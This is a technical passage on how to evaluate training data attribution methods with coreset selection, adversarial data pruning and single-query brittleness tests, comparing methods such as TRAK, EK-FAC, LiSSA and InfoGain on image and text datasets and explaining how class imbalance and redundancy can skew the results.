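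How high mislabelled images rank depends on the attribution method. A mislabelled image usually has a high loss and therefore a large gradient, which gives it large positive and negative influence scores. A gradient similarity that divides by the length of the training example's gradient scored only 0.030 on MNIST, so it ranked the mislabelled images near the end of the list. On a dataset with many wrong labels, using the mean absolute score could therefore give methods that normalise their gradients an advantage in a coreset selection test, for reasons that have little to do with how well they estimate contributions.

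Even with correct labels, most images help some queries and harm others. An image of a horse that resembles a deer may lower the loss on horses and raise it on deer by the same amount. Its signed mean is close to zero, but its mean absolute score is high. The absolute rule measures how strongly the model's outputs depend on an example, and the signed rule measures the example's net effect on performance.

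The signed mean is better justified in theory for the pruning test. If a(i, q) estimates how much the loss on q would rise without example i, then its average over queries estimates how much the average loss would rise, which is what the test measures. The mean absolute score estimates the average size of the changes, regardless of their direction. However, this argument applies to one example at a time, and the signed mean does not account for redundancy. In the table, it selects the near-copy before the unusual deer, which is the only image that helps the deer query.

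#### Rules that spread the selection over queries

Taking the highest score or the best rank makes it easier for an example to qualify through a single query, which helps with the unusual deer. But a query with a high loss has a large gradient, which raises its scores for many training examples, so a few difficult queries could supply most of the highest-scoring examples. Using the best rank removes these differences in scale, but the plain horse then ties for first place with a score of only 2. With 500 queries, up to 500 training examples can tie with a best rank of one, so the tester needs a second criterion to order them.

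Other approaches select a set directly from the full table and skip the global score. To apply InfoGain to many queries, Tailor and colleagues build the coreset one example at a time, adding whichever example x has the largest value of

(sum over queries q of c(x, q)²) / (σ² + v(x))

Here c(x, q) is the covariance between the model's outputs on x and q after training on the examples selected so far, and v(x) is the remaining variance of the output on x. Suppose x is an exact copy of a query, each output has a variance of 1 before training, and σ² is 0.1. The query adds 0.91 to the value of x at first, but only 0.04 once the coreset contains another copy. This is why the near-copy of the typical horse would drop down the list.

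The exact criterion would use the joint entropy of all 500 outputs. Tailor and colleagues ignore interactions between queries to keep the calculation manageable, so ten nearly identical queries count ten times.

Brajovic and colleagues solve an optimisation problem for each subset size instead. Their method, CDVM, adds up the scores that each query receives from the selected examples. It then maximises the total minus a penalty for any amount above a cap κ on a single query. If the total and the penalty have equal weight, this is the same as maximising

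sum over queries q of min(v_q, κ)

where v_q is the summed score for query q. With κ = 6, the best pair in the table is the typical horse and the unusual deer, with a capped total of 19. The typical horse and its near-copy reach only 12, because most of the copy's contribution lies above the cap.

Joint selection makes the outcome harder to interpret. If InfoGain with a greedy search produces a better coreset than TRAK with averaged scores, the advantage may come from the scores, the search or both. To compare only the scores, a tester should use the same combination rule for every method. Testing every method with two rules also shows whether the ranking of the methods depends on the rule.

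### Ranking the examples and cutting at several sizes

Sorting by global score is simple unless many scores are equal. At DualDA's sparser settings, the requested subset can be larger than the number of examples with non-zero scores. The remaining places are then filled by whichever zero-score examples the sorting routine returns first. If the data file lists the images class by class, these examples may all come from one class. Shuffling the data before sorting avoids this.

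Yolcu and colleagues cut each ranking at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Tailor and colleagues used coresets of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 images, or 0.2% to 10% of CIFAR-10. The two papers share only the 10% size, so a method may do well in one and badly in the other simply because the subset sizes differ.

Testing a ranking at only one subset size can be misleading. Brajovic and colleagues tested DataOob, a data valuation method that repeatedly trains on part of the data and scores the remaining examples by how well the new model predicts them. When they removed the highest-valued examples first, accuracy rose initially and later collapsed. When they removed those examples last, the small set that remained gave almost the best accuracy in their comparison. The highest-valued examples would therefore seem harmful in a test that removes little data but essential in one that removes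 most of it. A method that selects its examples jointly, such as CDVM, has no single ranking to cut, so the tester has to run the selection again for each size.

### Retraining

Each subset needs a new model trained from scratch, because continuing from the original weights would preserve much of what the network learned from the deleted images. The architecture, optimiser and data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips) normally stay the same.

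The length of training is harder to settle, because a smaller training set means fewer parameter updates per epoch (one pass through the set). Tailor and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 24 epochs in batches of 512 images. With the full 50,000 images, this gives 98 updates per epoch, or 2,352 in total. Their coreset models used the same procedure and number of epochs, so a coreset of 5,000 images gets 240 updates. A coreset of 500 or 100 images fits into one batch and gets only 24.

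With so few updates, the result depends on how quickly a network learns from the chosen images as well as on what they contain. This favors typical images, which a network usually learns sooner than unusual ones. Giving the random baseline equally few updates doesn't make the comparison neutral if a method selects harder images than a random draw would.

The alternative is to fix the number of updates. A network would then pass through the 500 images 2,352 times, which is enough to learn from difficult examples but also to memorise any wrong labels among them. Every run also takes as much computation as training on the full dataset. Fixing the number of epochs makes more sense if the purpose is to save computation, as it often is in coreset research. Fixing the number of updates is better for judging attribution scores, because the tester wants to know what information the selected examples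 contain. Under either rule, the training loss shows whether the small models have finished learning.

The choice matters little for mild pruning. Removing 10% of CIFAR-10 leaves 45,000 images, so 24 epochs take 2,112 updates, about a tenth fewer than with the full training set. After a 90% cut, the pruning test has the same problem as coreset selection.

#### Counting the runs

With nine subset sizes, the two tests require 18 retrained models per attribution method and seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). If the number of epochs is fixed, the compute for a run is roughly proportional to the size of its training set, and the 18 runs together use as much compute as nine runs on the full data. Five seeds bring this to 45 full runs. If the number of updates is fixed instead, the total for five seeds is 90 full runs.

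The DualXDA comparison covers 14 rankings on each dataset, counting the six settings of DualDA separately, so one seed requires retraining 252 models per dataset. Small image networks train fast enough for this. For large generative models, Deng and colleagues consider repeated retraining too computationally demanding, and they add that randomness in training makes such evaluations less reliable.

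### Random baselines and seeds

A retrained model's accuracy means little without a comparison. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that leading methods, which kept the examples a metric ranked as most important, did worse than random sampling when they kept only a small part of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 90% of the images removed, their method beat random selection by 7.04 percentage points and the earlier methods by at least 19.56, so even the best earlier method was about 12.5 points below random.

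The random baseline is the same retraining on random subsets of equal size. Keeping a random 10% of the data is the same as removing a random 90%, so one series of random subsets from 10% to 90% serves both tests and every attribution method. A method passes coreset selection if the model trained on its subset performs better than the baseline, and passes pruning if removing the examples it selects lowers performance below the baseline.

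Each seed should use a new random subset. A random draw of 100 images from CIFAR-10 contains about ten from each class, but counts of seven or thirteen are common, so a single lucky or unlucky draw could mislead. If the tester imposes class quotas on the attribution methods, the random subsets need the same quotas.

Tailor and colleagues report averages and standard errors over five seeds. Whether five is enough depends on the size of the difference being measured. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages over n seeds has a standard error of s × √(2/n). With s = 0.5 percentage points and n = 5, this is about 0.3 points, so a true difference of half a point could easily go unnoticed. Twenty seeds would halve the standard error. Small coresets often produce differences of many points, which a few seeds are enough to detect, but mild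 pruning may need many more seeds.

Starting the compared models from the same initial weights can remove some of this noise. In the coreset experiment, Tailor and colleagues started each retrained model from the same initial weights as the full-data model with that seed. This mainly tests whether the selected examples matter to that particular model. Fresh initial weights test whether the examples also matter to other networks trained by the same recipe, which is closer to what a user of the data wants to know. An attribution score computed from one trained network may do worse with fresh weights, because it partly reflects randomness in that network's training.

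### The summary formulas

Yolcu and colleagues condense the results at nine sizes into one number per test. Write L_CS(p) for the test loss after training on only the top p percent, and L_DP(p) for the test loss after training without the top p percent. The summaries are weighted averages over p = 10, 20, …, 90:

Coreset selection summary = [sum of (1/p) × L_CS(p)] / [sum of 1/p]

Adversarial data pruning summary = [sum of (1/p) × L_DP(p)] / [sum of 1/p]

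Lower values are better for the first formula, and higher values are better for the second. The weights 1/p add up to about 0.283, so the 10% cut has 0.1/0.283, or about 35%, of the total weight. The 20% cut has 18%, the 30% cut 12%, and the 90% cut less than 4%.

For coreset selection, this weighting gives the most weight to the setting where the attribution methods differ most. Training on the top 10% of CIFAR-10 produced accuracies up to 46 percentage points apart. In the pruning test, it gives the most weight to the smallest removal, where the methods differ least. Accuracies were within four points of one another after removing the top 10% of the data, but spanned 43 points after removing the top 90%.

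Multiplying each range by its weight, using accuracy in place of loss, gives a rough estimate of how much each cut can affect a summary. The 10% cut can separate two methods by up to 16 points in the coreset summary but by only 1.4 points in the pruning summary. The 90% cut has a much larger range but contributes at most 1.7 points to the pruning summary. Small differences between pruning summaries could therefore come from training noise at the 10% cut, and equal gaps in the two summaries are not comparable.

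One reason to give small removals more weight is that removing 10% of the training data tests the examples a method ranks highest, whereas removing 90% leaves a model trained only on the lowest-ranked tenth. At that size, the pruning test becomes a coreset selection test for the bottom of the ranking, so reversing the weights to favour large removals would create a different problem. Plotting the loss at every removal size, with the random baseline on the same graph, avoids having to choose a weighting.

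In the DualXDA evaluation, the coreset accuracy tables list results by the share of top-ranked data used for training, but the pruning tables list them by the share of bottom-ranked data that remains. The pruning column headed "90%" therefore gives the accuracy after removing the top 10%, which corresponds to p = 10 in the formula. This is the mildest cut, but readers will mistake it for the most severe if they take the heading to mean the share removed.

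Brajovic and colleagues point out that some evaluations of data values remove the lowest-valued examples first, while others remove the highest-valued first. Removing the lowest-valued first produces a coreset selection curve read from right to left, and removing the highest-valued first produces a pruning curve.

### The brittleness test for single queries

The brittleness test applies the idea of pruning to one prediction at a time, so it needs no global score. Tailor and colleagues adapted their version from Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. It proceeds as follows:

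1. Train a model on the full training set and choose test examples that it classifies correctly. Tailor and colleagues used 100 queries for CIFAR-10.
2. For one query, rank the training examples that belong to the query's class by their attribution scores.
3. Remove the top k examples, starting with the smallest k, and retrain from scratch. For CIFAR-10, k went from 200 to 1,200 in steps of 200.
4. If the new model misclassifies the query, record k and stop. Otherwise, move to the next larger k and retrain again.
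5. After repeating this for every query, report for each k the share of queries that became wrong after k or fewer removals.

A method does well if many predictions become wrong after few removals. The suitable number of removals, k, depends on the dataset. Tailor and colleagues removed 50 to 300 examples from a quarter of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and 20 to 120 from RTE, a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

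#### Restricting the removals to one class

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so removing 1,200 horse images deletes 24% of that class. Removing any 1,200 of them makes the new model somewhat less likely to predict "horse". Some attribution methods return mostly images of the query's own class, so this effect would give them an advantage in an unrestricted test. If every method has to select images from that class, the class shrinks by the same amount each time, and the remaining differences come from which images each method selects.

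Under this restriction, a method gets no credit for finding influential images in other classes. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have increased the advantage of their own methods. Bae and colleagues did not restrict the attribution methods, but their random baseline removes only examples of the query's class. That makes it much stricter than random removal from the whole training set, which would remove only about 120 horses among 1,200 images.

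#### Chance failures

A retrained model can misclassify a query by chance, and the stopping rule makes such errors more likely to affect the result because one misclassification at any size is enough to stop. If each retraining had a 2% chance of producing such an error, about 11% of queries would be misclassified at least once in six retrainings. The random baseline has to follow the same stopping rule so that it includes these errors too.

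Bae and colleagues reduce chance misclassifications in two ways. They accept a query only if models trained with five different seeds all classify it correctly, which excludes most borderline cases. They also retrain three times for each removal and count the query as misclassified only if the retrained models misclassify it on average. With 100 queries, six values of k and three seeds, this requires retraining 1,800 models. Tailor and colleagues control the noise by retraining from the same initial weights with the same order of data. This takes less compute but controls the noise less completely, since deleting examples changes the composition of the batches.

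Ilyas and colleagues measured the margin, which is how far the correct class is ahead of the alternatives, in an experiment that changed labels instead of deleting images. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the most likely wrong class according to their models. They then gave that label to the k training images that their datamodel weighted most heavily, with k ranging from 2 to 256. They trained 20 networks on each altered dataset and estimated how many labels they would have to change to bring the expected margin to zero. The margin gives more information about each retrained model than a count of errors does, because it can show that a removal or relabelling has weakened a prediction before the prediction becomes wrong.

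The test also works for outputs other than class labels. *DATE-LM* (2025) applies it to false facts planted in a language model's training data. It removes the ten top-ranked examples for each entity, retrains the model, and measures how often the model still gives the false answer.

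## What the two tests show on image classifiers

Two studies compare attribution methods on image classifiers by both keeping and removing the highest-scored examples. Yolcu and colleagues ran coreset selection and adversarial data pruning on three image datasets. Tailor and colleagues ran coreset selection on CIFAR-10, but for removal they used the brittleness test, which deletes examples for one query at a time.

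### Accuracy at the two ends of each ranking

The three collections are MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Yolcu and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on MNIST, an 18-layer ResNet (a standard type of image network) on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet on AwA2.

The table gives test accuracy, in percent, after training on the top-ranked tenth and on the bottom-ranked tenth of the training images. Training on the bottom tenth is the most severe pruning test because it removes the top 90% of images, so low accuracy there counts in the method's favour. C controls how sparse DualDA's scores are, and the two DualDA rows show a sparse setting (C = 10) and a dense one (C = 10⁻⁷).

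| Method | MNIST top | MNIST bottom | CIFAR-10 top | CIFAR-10 bottom | AwA2 top | AwA2 bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualDA, C = 10 | 98.35 | 97.74 | 56.90 | 70.69 | 87.09 | 12.07 |
| DualDA, C = 10⁻⁷ | 43.20 | 63.35 | 24.10 | 29.40 | 57.89 | 46.50 |
| LiSSA | 97.09 | 98.18 | 68.71 | 71.19 | 16.27 | 9.19 |
| Arnoldi | 98.18 | 74.96 | 40.39 | 65.75 | 63.79 | 79.95 |
| EK-FAC | 98.41 | 74.76 | 35.79 | 63.28 | 59.59 | 78.06 |
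| TracIn | 97.20 | 78.38 | 28.18 | 60.69 | 65.54 | 54.84 |
| GradDot | 98.31 | 72.66 | 38.95 | 61.31 | 56.75 | 84.48 |
| GradCos | 94.50 | 93.93 | 27.48 | 44.51 | 82.41 | 73.64 |
| TRAK | 98.38 | 82.69 | 38.23 | 65.79 | 67.41 | 85.99 |
| Representer Points | 98.43 | 76.83 | 45.89 | 67.93 | 72.29 | 86.21 |

The full results cover 14 rankings per collection, including four more settings of DualDA. They give one accuracy per subset, without error bars, and some of the variation is clearly noise. On CIFAR-10, training on LiSSA's top 30% gave 79.71%, the top 40% gave 75.63% and the top 50% gave 80.40%. Each subset contains the smaller ones, so the dip at 40% is probably due to chance in training. Differences of up to about four points on CIFAR-10 therefore deserve little weight.

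A method may also have done poorly because of how Yolcu and colleagues had to run it. To save memory, they compressed the gradients for TracIn, GradDot and GradCos to 128 random projections, compared with 2,048 for TRAK. This compression can make two unrelated gradients look mildly similar. The typical error in their cosine similarity is about one divided by the square root of the number of projections, or 0.09 for 128 and 0.02 for 2,048.

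None of the results includes a comparison with a random subset of equal size. An earlier version of the paper gave the score a random ranking would get on other metrics, but it didn't include either retraining test. The top and bottom tenths of a random ranking would give equal accuracy on average, because both would contain the same mix of images. A large accuracy gap between the top and bottom tenths of an attribution ranking therefore shows that the ranking separates different kinds of training image, but not whether either tenth is better than a random one.

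On CIFAR-10, the bottom tenth gave higher accuracy than the top tenth for all 14 rankings. The gap ranged from 2 points for LiSSA to 36 points for DualDA with C = 10⁻⁵. The top tenth did better for ten of the 14 rankings on MNIST and for eight on AwA2. EK-FAC's top tenth gave accuracy 24 points higher than its bottom tenth on MNIST but 27 points lower on CIFAR-10, so results on one dataset don't reliably predict results on another.

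### Opposite winners on CIFAR-10

The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders on CIFAR-10. Across the 14 rankings, the rank correlation between accuracy on the top tenth and accuracy on the bottom tenth is 0.92, and high accuracy is a good result in coreset selection but a bad one in pruning. LiSSA came first in coreset selection and twelfth in pruning, while GradCos came twelfth in coreset selection and third in pruning. The correlation is still 0.88 without the six DualDA settings, which are variants of one method.

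A likely explanation is that the rankings differ mainly in how strongly they sort the images by some property, such as difficulty or class. The more strongly a ranking sorts the images, the narrower the set at each end and the lower both accuracies. A ranking that sorts weakly therefore scores better on coreset selection and worse on pruning, even if the property has little to do with an image's contribution.

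DualDA shows the same conflict within a single method. With C = 10, its top tenth gave 56.90%, second only to LiSSA, but its bottom tenth gave 70.69%, one of the weaker pruning results. With C = 10⁻⁷, it had the best pruning result, 29.40%, and the second-worst coreset result, 24.10%. Yolcu and colleagues report DualDA's pruning result with the setting that suits that test, but a user who needs one ranking for both purposes would have to accept a weaker result on one of them.

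The conflict did not appear on MNIST or AwA2. The same correlation is 0.15 on MNIST and −0.07 on AwA2, so the methods' ranking on one test barely predicts their ranking on the other.

### Four patterns in the results

Each accuracy in a pair in the table can be high or low, which gives four patterns. The published results include the accuracies but not the selected images, so the explanations below are inferences from the accuracies.

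#### High at the top, low at the bottom

With MNIST images ranked by EK-FAC, a network trained on the top tenth reached 98.41% accuracy, while one trained on the bottom tenth reached 74.76%. An informative ranking should produce a gap like this, with the top images alone being enough to train a good network.

Most of the evidence here comes from pruning, because almost any varied tenth of MNIST (6,000 digits) is enough to train an accurate classifier. Eight of the 14 rankings reached between 98.18% and 98.43% accuracy with their top tenths, and LiSSA reached 98.18% with its bottom tenth. EK-FAC and DualDA with C = 10 differ by 0.06 percentage points in coreset selection but by 23 in pruning.

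EK-FAC's bottom tenth must therefore lack something important. It probably consists of images that the network fits almost perfectly, whose gradients are close to zero and whose scores are therefore low for every query. Such images would resemble one another, so the subset would lack unusual handwriting and perhaps contain few examples of some digits.

DualDA with C = 10 on AwA2 has the largest gap, with 87.09% accuracy from the top-ranked images and 12.07% from the bottom-ranked ones. The top figure is the best coreset result on AwA2, but the bottom one may be an artefact of how the sorting routine handled ties. As the retained share of bottom-ranked images rose from 10% to 70%, accuracy rose almost linearly (12, 26, 37, 51, 62, 73 and 84%), then reached 94% at 80% and levelled off. Learning curves usually rise steeply and then flatten, as TRAK's did on the same dataset, with 86, 89 and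 89% for the bottom 10, 20 and 30%.

One would expect a straight line if each additional tenth of the data added a few new kinds of animal. At a sparse setting, many images score exactly zero, and a sorting routine may leave them in the order the files are stored. AwA2 keeps each animal's images in a separate folder, so the bottom tenth could contain nearly all the zero-score images of a few animals and none of the others.

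The results fit this explanation well. Suppose a quarter of the images have non-zero scores. The classes in the bottom tenth of the data would then make up about 13% of the collection, and a network that correctly classifies 93% of the images from those classes would score about 12% overall. The zero-score images would run out at 75%, just before the curve levels off. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose files mix the classes, the bottom tenth at the same setting gave 97.74% and 70.69%. If the explanation is right, the pruning result on AwA2 reflects file order and is weak evidence about the attribution scores. The coreset result would still hold, because the top tenth would contain only images with non-zero scores.

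#### High at both ends

In the coreset test on CIFAR-10, training on the top tenth of LiSSA's ranking gave the highest accuracy, 68.71%, nearly 12 points above the next ranking. Training on its bottom tenth gave slightly more, 71.19%. A ranking that barely separates the images would produce this result, so LiSSA may have scored highest because its top tenth was close to a random sample, while the other methods' top tenths were worse than one.

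The missing random baseline would help settle this. In an image-classification experiment by Zheng and colleagues, random selection gave 79.04% accuracy with 90% of the data removed, while two methods that keep the examples they score as most important gave 34.03% and 28.06%. Both methods beat random selection when less than 70% of the data was removed. The training procedure was different, so these accuracies can't serve as a baseline for LiSSA, but they make it plausible that a random tenth of the data would have beaten most of the top tenths in the table.

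LiSSA's lead also depended on the subset size. With the top 40% of CIFAR-10, it reached 75.63%, behind several other methods. TracIn had one of the lowest results with the top 10%, at 28.18%, but the second highest with the top 40%, at 78.10%.

#### Low at both ends

On AwA2, a model trained on the tenth of the images that LiSSA ranked highest reached 16.27% accuracy, and one trained on the lowest-ranked tenth reached 9.19%. GradCos reached 82.41% and 73.64% with subsets of the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain LiSSA's low accuracy. LiSSA probably ranked images of the same class close together, which left most kinds of animal out of both subsets.

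One way to check this is to add the accuracies of the networks trained on the two sides of a cut. If every class lies wholly on one side, each network can recognise only the classes it was trained on. The two networks then can't both classify the same test image correctly, so their accuracies add up to at most 100%. For LiSSA, the totals at the nine cuts lie between 96% and 116%, which is close to what a complete division by class would allow. For TRAK, they lie between 161% and 186%.

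This grouping gave LiSSA the worst coreset result on AwA2 and the best pruning result. Removing nearly every photograph of an animal will damage a classifier, but it doesn't require knowing which of those photographs matter.

On MNIST, the densest setting of DualDA, C = 10⁻⁹, again had the worst coreset result (40.81% accuracy with the top-ranked data) and the best pruning result (53.28% with the bottom-ranked data). Training on the top 70% of the data gave only 89.40%, while all but one of the other rankings reached at least 98.56% at that size. MNIST has ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so 89% is about what a network would score if it had learned nine of them and seen almost no examples of the tenth. With the top 80%, accuracy rose to 98.66%.

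#### Low at the top, high at the bottom

On AwA2, a network trained on the tenth of images that TRAK scored highest reached 67.41% accuracy, while one trained on the lowest-scoring tenth reached 85.99%. The highest-scoring images were also less useful for training than the lowest-scoring ones with Arnoldi, EK-FAC, GradDot and Representer Points.

TRAK multiplies each training image's score by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's correct label. Other things being equal, a difficult image with p = 0.5 scores fifty times as high as an easy one with p = 0.99. Averaging absolute scores over the test set therefore tends to put difficult images first, including ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Yolcu and colleagues show an AwA2 photograph labelled "collie" that also contains a dalmatian. DualDA gave it the most negative score for a query showing a dalmatian, and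 taking the absolute value would turn that into a high global score.

GradCos removes the effect of gradient length. On AwA2, its top tenth did better than its bottom tenth, which supports this explanation. On CIFAR-10, however, GradCos also did worse with its top tenth, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

TRAK's disadvantage on AwA2 disappeared as soon as the subset was larger. The top 20% gave higher accuracy than the bottom 20% (89.80% versus 88.79%). On CIFAR-10, the disadvantage persisted even at half the data, where the top half gave slightly lower accuracy than the bottom half (75.96% versus 78.36%).

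### Removing only the top tenth

On CIFAR-10, accuracy after removing the top 10%, the mildest cut, ranged from 78.39% to 82.31% across the 14 rankings. Removing the bottom 10% gave almost the same range, from 78.64% to 81.79%. The averages were 80.8% and 80.7%, respectively. For nine of the 14 rankings, the network was more accurate without the top 10% than without the bottom 10%.

At this size, the test therefore showed almost no difference between the images the methods scored highest and lowest. DualDA's dense settings are a possible exception. With C = 10⁻⁷, removing the top tenth gave 78.39% and removing the bottom tenth gave 81.73%, but this 3.3-point gap is within the variation that noise seems to cause.

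Yolcu and colleagues say the differences are small because it is hard to eliminate unique information by removing a small part of the dataset. The remaining 45,000 images include about 4,500 per class, so most of the deleted images probably have close substitutes. Feldman and Zhang removed far fewer images from CIFAR-100 and accuracy fell by 2.54 points, but that dataset has only 500 images per class. Ranking by absolute scores may also have reduced the damage, because it deletes harmful images along with helpful ones.

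GradCos's pruning performance depends heavily on how much data is removed. Removing the top 10% of its ranking left the highest accuracy of all 14 rankings, so it was the worst at pruning at that size, but at 90% only the two densest settings of DualDA lowered accuracy more. The 10% cut carries more than a third of the weight in the pruning summary, even though the CIFAR-10 differences at that cut are mostly noise.

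Results on the other datasets were similar. On MNIST, accuracy after removing the top tenth ranged from 97.88% to 98.86%. On AwA2, it ranged from 92.52% to 94.19% for every ranking except LiSSA's, where it fell to 85.95%, a loss consistent with removing several whole classes.

### Single-query removal and coresets

Tailor and colleagues compared two methods of their own, InfoLoss and InfoGain, with TRAK, EK-FAC, GradDot, RepSim and random selection. RepSim ranks training examples by how similar their representations just before the network's last layer are to the query's. InfoLoss selects examples to remove, while InfoGain selects examples to train on alone. They also tested a version of InfoGain that needs less compute because it leaves the denominator σ² + v(x) out of the selection rule. Each step is then a similarity search, which a vector database can do quickly.

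#### Results on the brittleness test

On CIFAR-10, with a nine-layer ResNet, removing the training images chosen by the three information-based methods caused the most queries to be misclassified at every removal size. InfoGain led at small and medium sizes, and InfoLoss was slightly ahead at the largest, 1,200 images. TRAK came very close, with a curve that mostly overlapped theirs.

The results on Fashion-MNIST were clearer. Using a small fully connected network, Tailor and colleagues found that all three of their methods caused substantially more errors than any other method, and that the gap widened as they removed more images. The version of InfoGain that needs less compute was usually the best, and EK-FAC came closest among the other methods.

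The third dataset, RTE, is a language task, and the model used for it was BERT. EK-FAC tended to do best at the smaller removal sizes, while InfoLoss and InfoGain caught up at the larger ones. The less compute-intensive version of InfoGain did worse than the full version but better than the remaining methods. Across the three datasets, the best existing method was TRAK on one and EK-FAC on the other two, and the new methods did not outperform the existing ones on every task.

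#### Results on coreset selection

The coreset results were quite different. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the training set, accuracy was 35.3% for InfoGain, 30.8% for random selection, 23.2% for EK-FAC and 15.7% for TRAK. Guessing would give 10%, so TRAK's selection improved on guessing by only 5.7 points, compared with 20.8 points for random selection. TRAK had been the strongest existing method in the CIFAR-10 brittleness test, but EK-FAC beat it here by 7.5 points.

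GradDot and RepSim also did worse than random selection. InfoGain was the best method at nearly every size from 100 to 5,000 images, with the clearest advantage at small sizes. With 1,000 images, it reached 44.2%, compared with 40.8% for random selection. The version of InfoGain that needs less compute did almost as well, especially for larger coresets.

These results make it more likely that many of the top tenths in the comparison by Yolcu and colleagues were also worse than random on CIFAR-10. Each top tenth contained 5,000 images, the same number as the largest coresets that Tailor and colleagues tested, and three of the methods appear in both studies. However, the studies used different networks and combined the scores differently, so their results are only indirectly comparable.

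#### Why TRAK did well on one test and badly on the other

TRAK's two results are compatible because the tests required different selections. The brittleness test required images that mattered to one query, chosen only from that query's own class. For the coreset, Tailor and colleagues averaged TRAK's scores over 500 queries and took the images with the highest averages from the whole training set. The coreset had to cover ten classes, but the averaging did not prevent most of its images from coming from a few of them. Reruns with equal numbers of images per class showed that class imbalance accounted for much of the shortfall.

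The two tests differ in the number of queries and the pool of candidates, as well as in whether examples are removed or kept, so the contrast cannot be attributed to removing versus keeping alone. Separating these effects would require a pruning test with the same global scores.

The results for InfoLoss are more direct evidence that the two aims conflict. It was among the best methods for removal but much weaker than InfoGain for coresets, although both use the same model of uncertainty and a greedy search. Tailor and colleagues explain that InfoLoss searches for images whose removal would most disrupt a prediction, and these need not be jointly informative about many queries.

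InfoGain did well on both tests, so a method doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. But it had some advantages over the existing methods. It chooses images jointly, whereas the others add up separate scores. Tailor and colleagues also ran TRAK on a single model instead of averaging over several, as its inventors proposed doing.

They also tuned InfoGain's noise level separately for each test, so the two tests may have used different levels. For the brittleness test, they chose the value that most changed the margins of 25 held-out queries. The results show that InfoGain can be adapted to both tests, but not that a single fixed ranking would do well on both.

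## What makes the tests mislead, and how to correct for it

A ranking can fail coreset selection, or do well at pruning, for reasons largely unrelated to how accurately it estimates contributions. The selected examples may come from too few classes, duplicate one another, or be mostly difficult and mislabelled cases. Even accurate scores for single examples may add up to a wrong estimate for a group. These problems often occur in the same subset, so a tester who corrects one may still face another.

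### Class imbalance

Sorting CIFAR-10 by class, with the horses first, ranks the training images without any attribution. The top tenth is all 5,000 horses. A network trained on them can only learn to predict "horse", which gives 10% accuracy. A network trained on the other 45,000 images never predicts "horse", so it loses about a tenth of its correct predictions. In the comparison by Yolcu and colleagues, removing the horses would lower accuracy to about 73%. With a tenth of the images kept or removed, sorting by class would have come last in coreset selection and first in pruning.

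Counting the selected examples in each class reveals the problem before any retraining. Class entropy condenses the counts into one number:

class entropy = −(sum over classes c of p_c log p_c)

Here p_c is the share of the subset that belongs to class c. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 2.30 for ten equally common classes and 0.69 for two. After retraining, a sign of class imbalance is that the network does well on some classes and gets almost everything wrong on others.

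The usual remedy is to set a quota for each class and fill it with that class's highest-scored examples. Tailor and colleagues reran their CIFAR-10 coreset test with equal quotas for TRAK, EK-FAC, GradDot and RepSim, all of which had done worse than random selection. All four improved substantially, and the strongest of them often overtook InfoLoss. Both versions of InfoGain stayed ahead, so the four methods chose less useful images than InfoGain did even within each class.

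Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025), in *Coresets from Trajectories*, call selection within classes standard practice and score each example only against others with the same label. An attribution method tested without class quotas therefore faces a harder task than most coreset methods do. If the test set's classes differ in size, the quotas should follow its proportions, since equal quotas would give rare classes too much of the subset.

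Quotas also work for pruning. If the tester removes the same share of every class, no class disappears, and any extra damage must come from the choice of images within each class. LiSSA won the pruning test on AwA2, probably because it deleted whole classes of animal, so that test is an obvious candidate for a rerun with quotas.

### The interaction-aware method

A quota corrects the selection without changing the scores. Heo and colleagues instead change the score, so that an example loses value when the subset already contains similar ones. They tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a pool of 5,000 training images from each. They trained a small network on the pool, used each method to select between 500 and 5,000 images, and trained a network from scratch on each selection.

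First-order influence, which adds up individual scores, led to a higher test loss than random selection. Class entropy showed why. At small sizes its subsets came from only a few classes, and a network cannot learn a class that it never sees. The interaction-aware method matched the class entropy of random selection at every size, and Heo and colleagues report the lowest test loss for it throughout. (At 5,000 images every method selects the whole pool, so only the smaller sizes tell the methods apart.)

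The method starts from the same quantities as the influence function. Write u_i for H⁻¹g_i, which gives the direction and size of the parameter shift that example i causes, and u_S for the sum of these shifts over a set S. Write g_f and H_f for the gradient and Hessian of the average loss on held-out data. The estimated change in that loss when S joins the training set is

−(1/N) g_f · u_S + (1/2N²) u_S · H_f u_S

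The first term is the ordinary influence estimate, with its sign reversed because S is joining the data instead of leaving it. The second is the interaction term, which comes from continuing the approximation of the held-out loss to second order. It splits into one contribution for each pair of examples:

κ(i, j) = u_i · H_f u_j

A positive κ means the two examples change the held-out loss in similar ways, so the benefit of having both is less than the sum of their separate benefits. If κ is negative, the combined benefit is greater than that sum.

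In logistic regression with two classes, the sign of κ has a simple interpretation. If y is an example's label (0 or 1) and σ is the probability that the model gives to label 1, then

κ(a, b) = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b) × similarity of the inputs a and b

Two similar inputs with the same label have errors of the same sign, so κ is positive and the second input is partly redundant. If their labels differ, the errors have opposite signs and κ is negative. Such a pair is useful for locating the boundary between the classes.

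For deep networks with C classes, the errors become vectors and the inputs' gradients replace the inputs. Suppose the network gives probability 1 − δ to the correct class and divides δ evenly among the others. The dot product of two error vectors is then δ²C/(C − 1) if the labels agree and −δ²C/(C − 1)² if they differ. With ten classes, the penalty for two similar images of the same class is nine times as large as the bonus for two similar images of different classes. This favors spreading the choices over the classes, even without a quota.

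Selection proceeds greedily. At each step the method adds the example i with the lowest value of

−b_i + (sum over each j in S of c(i, j)) + ½ c(i, i)

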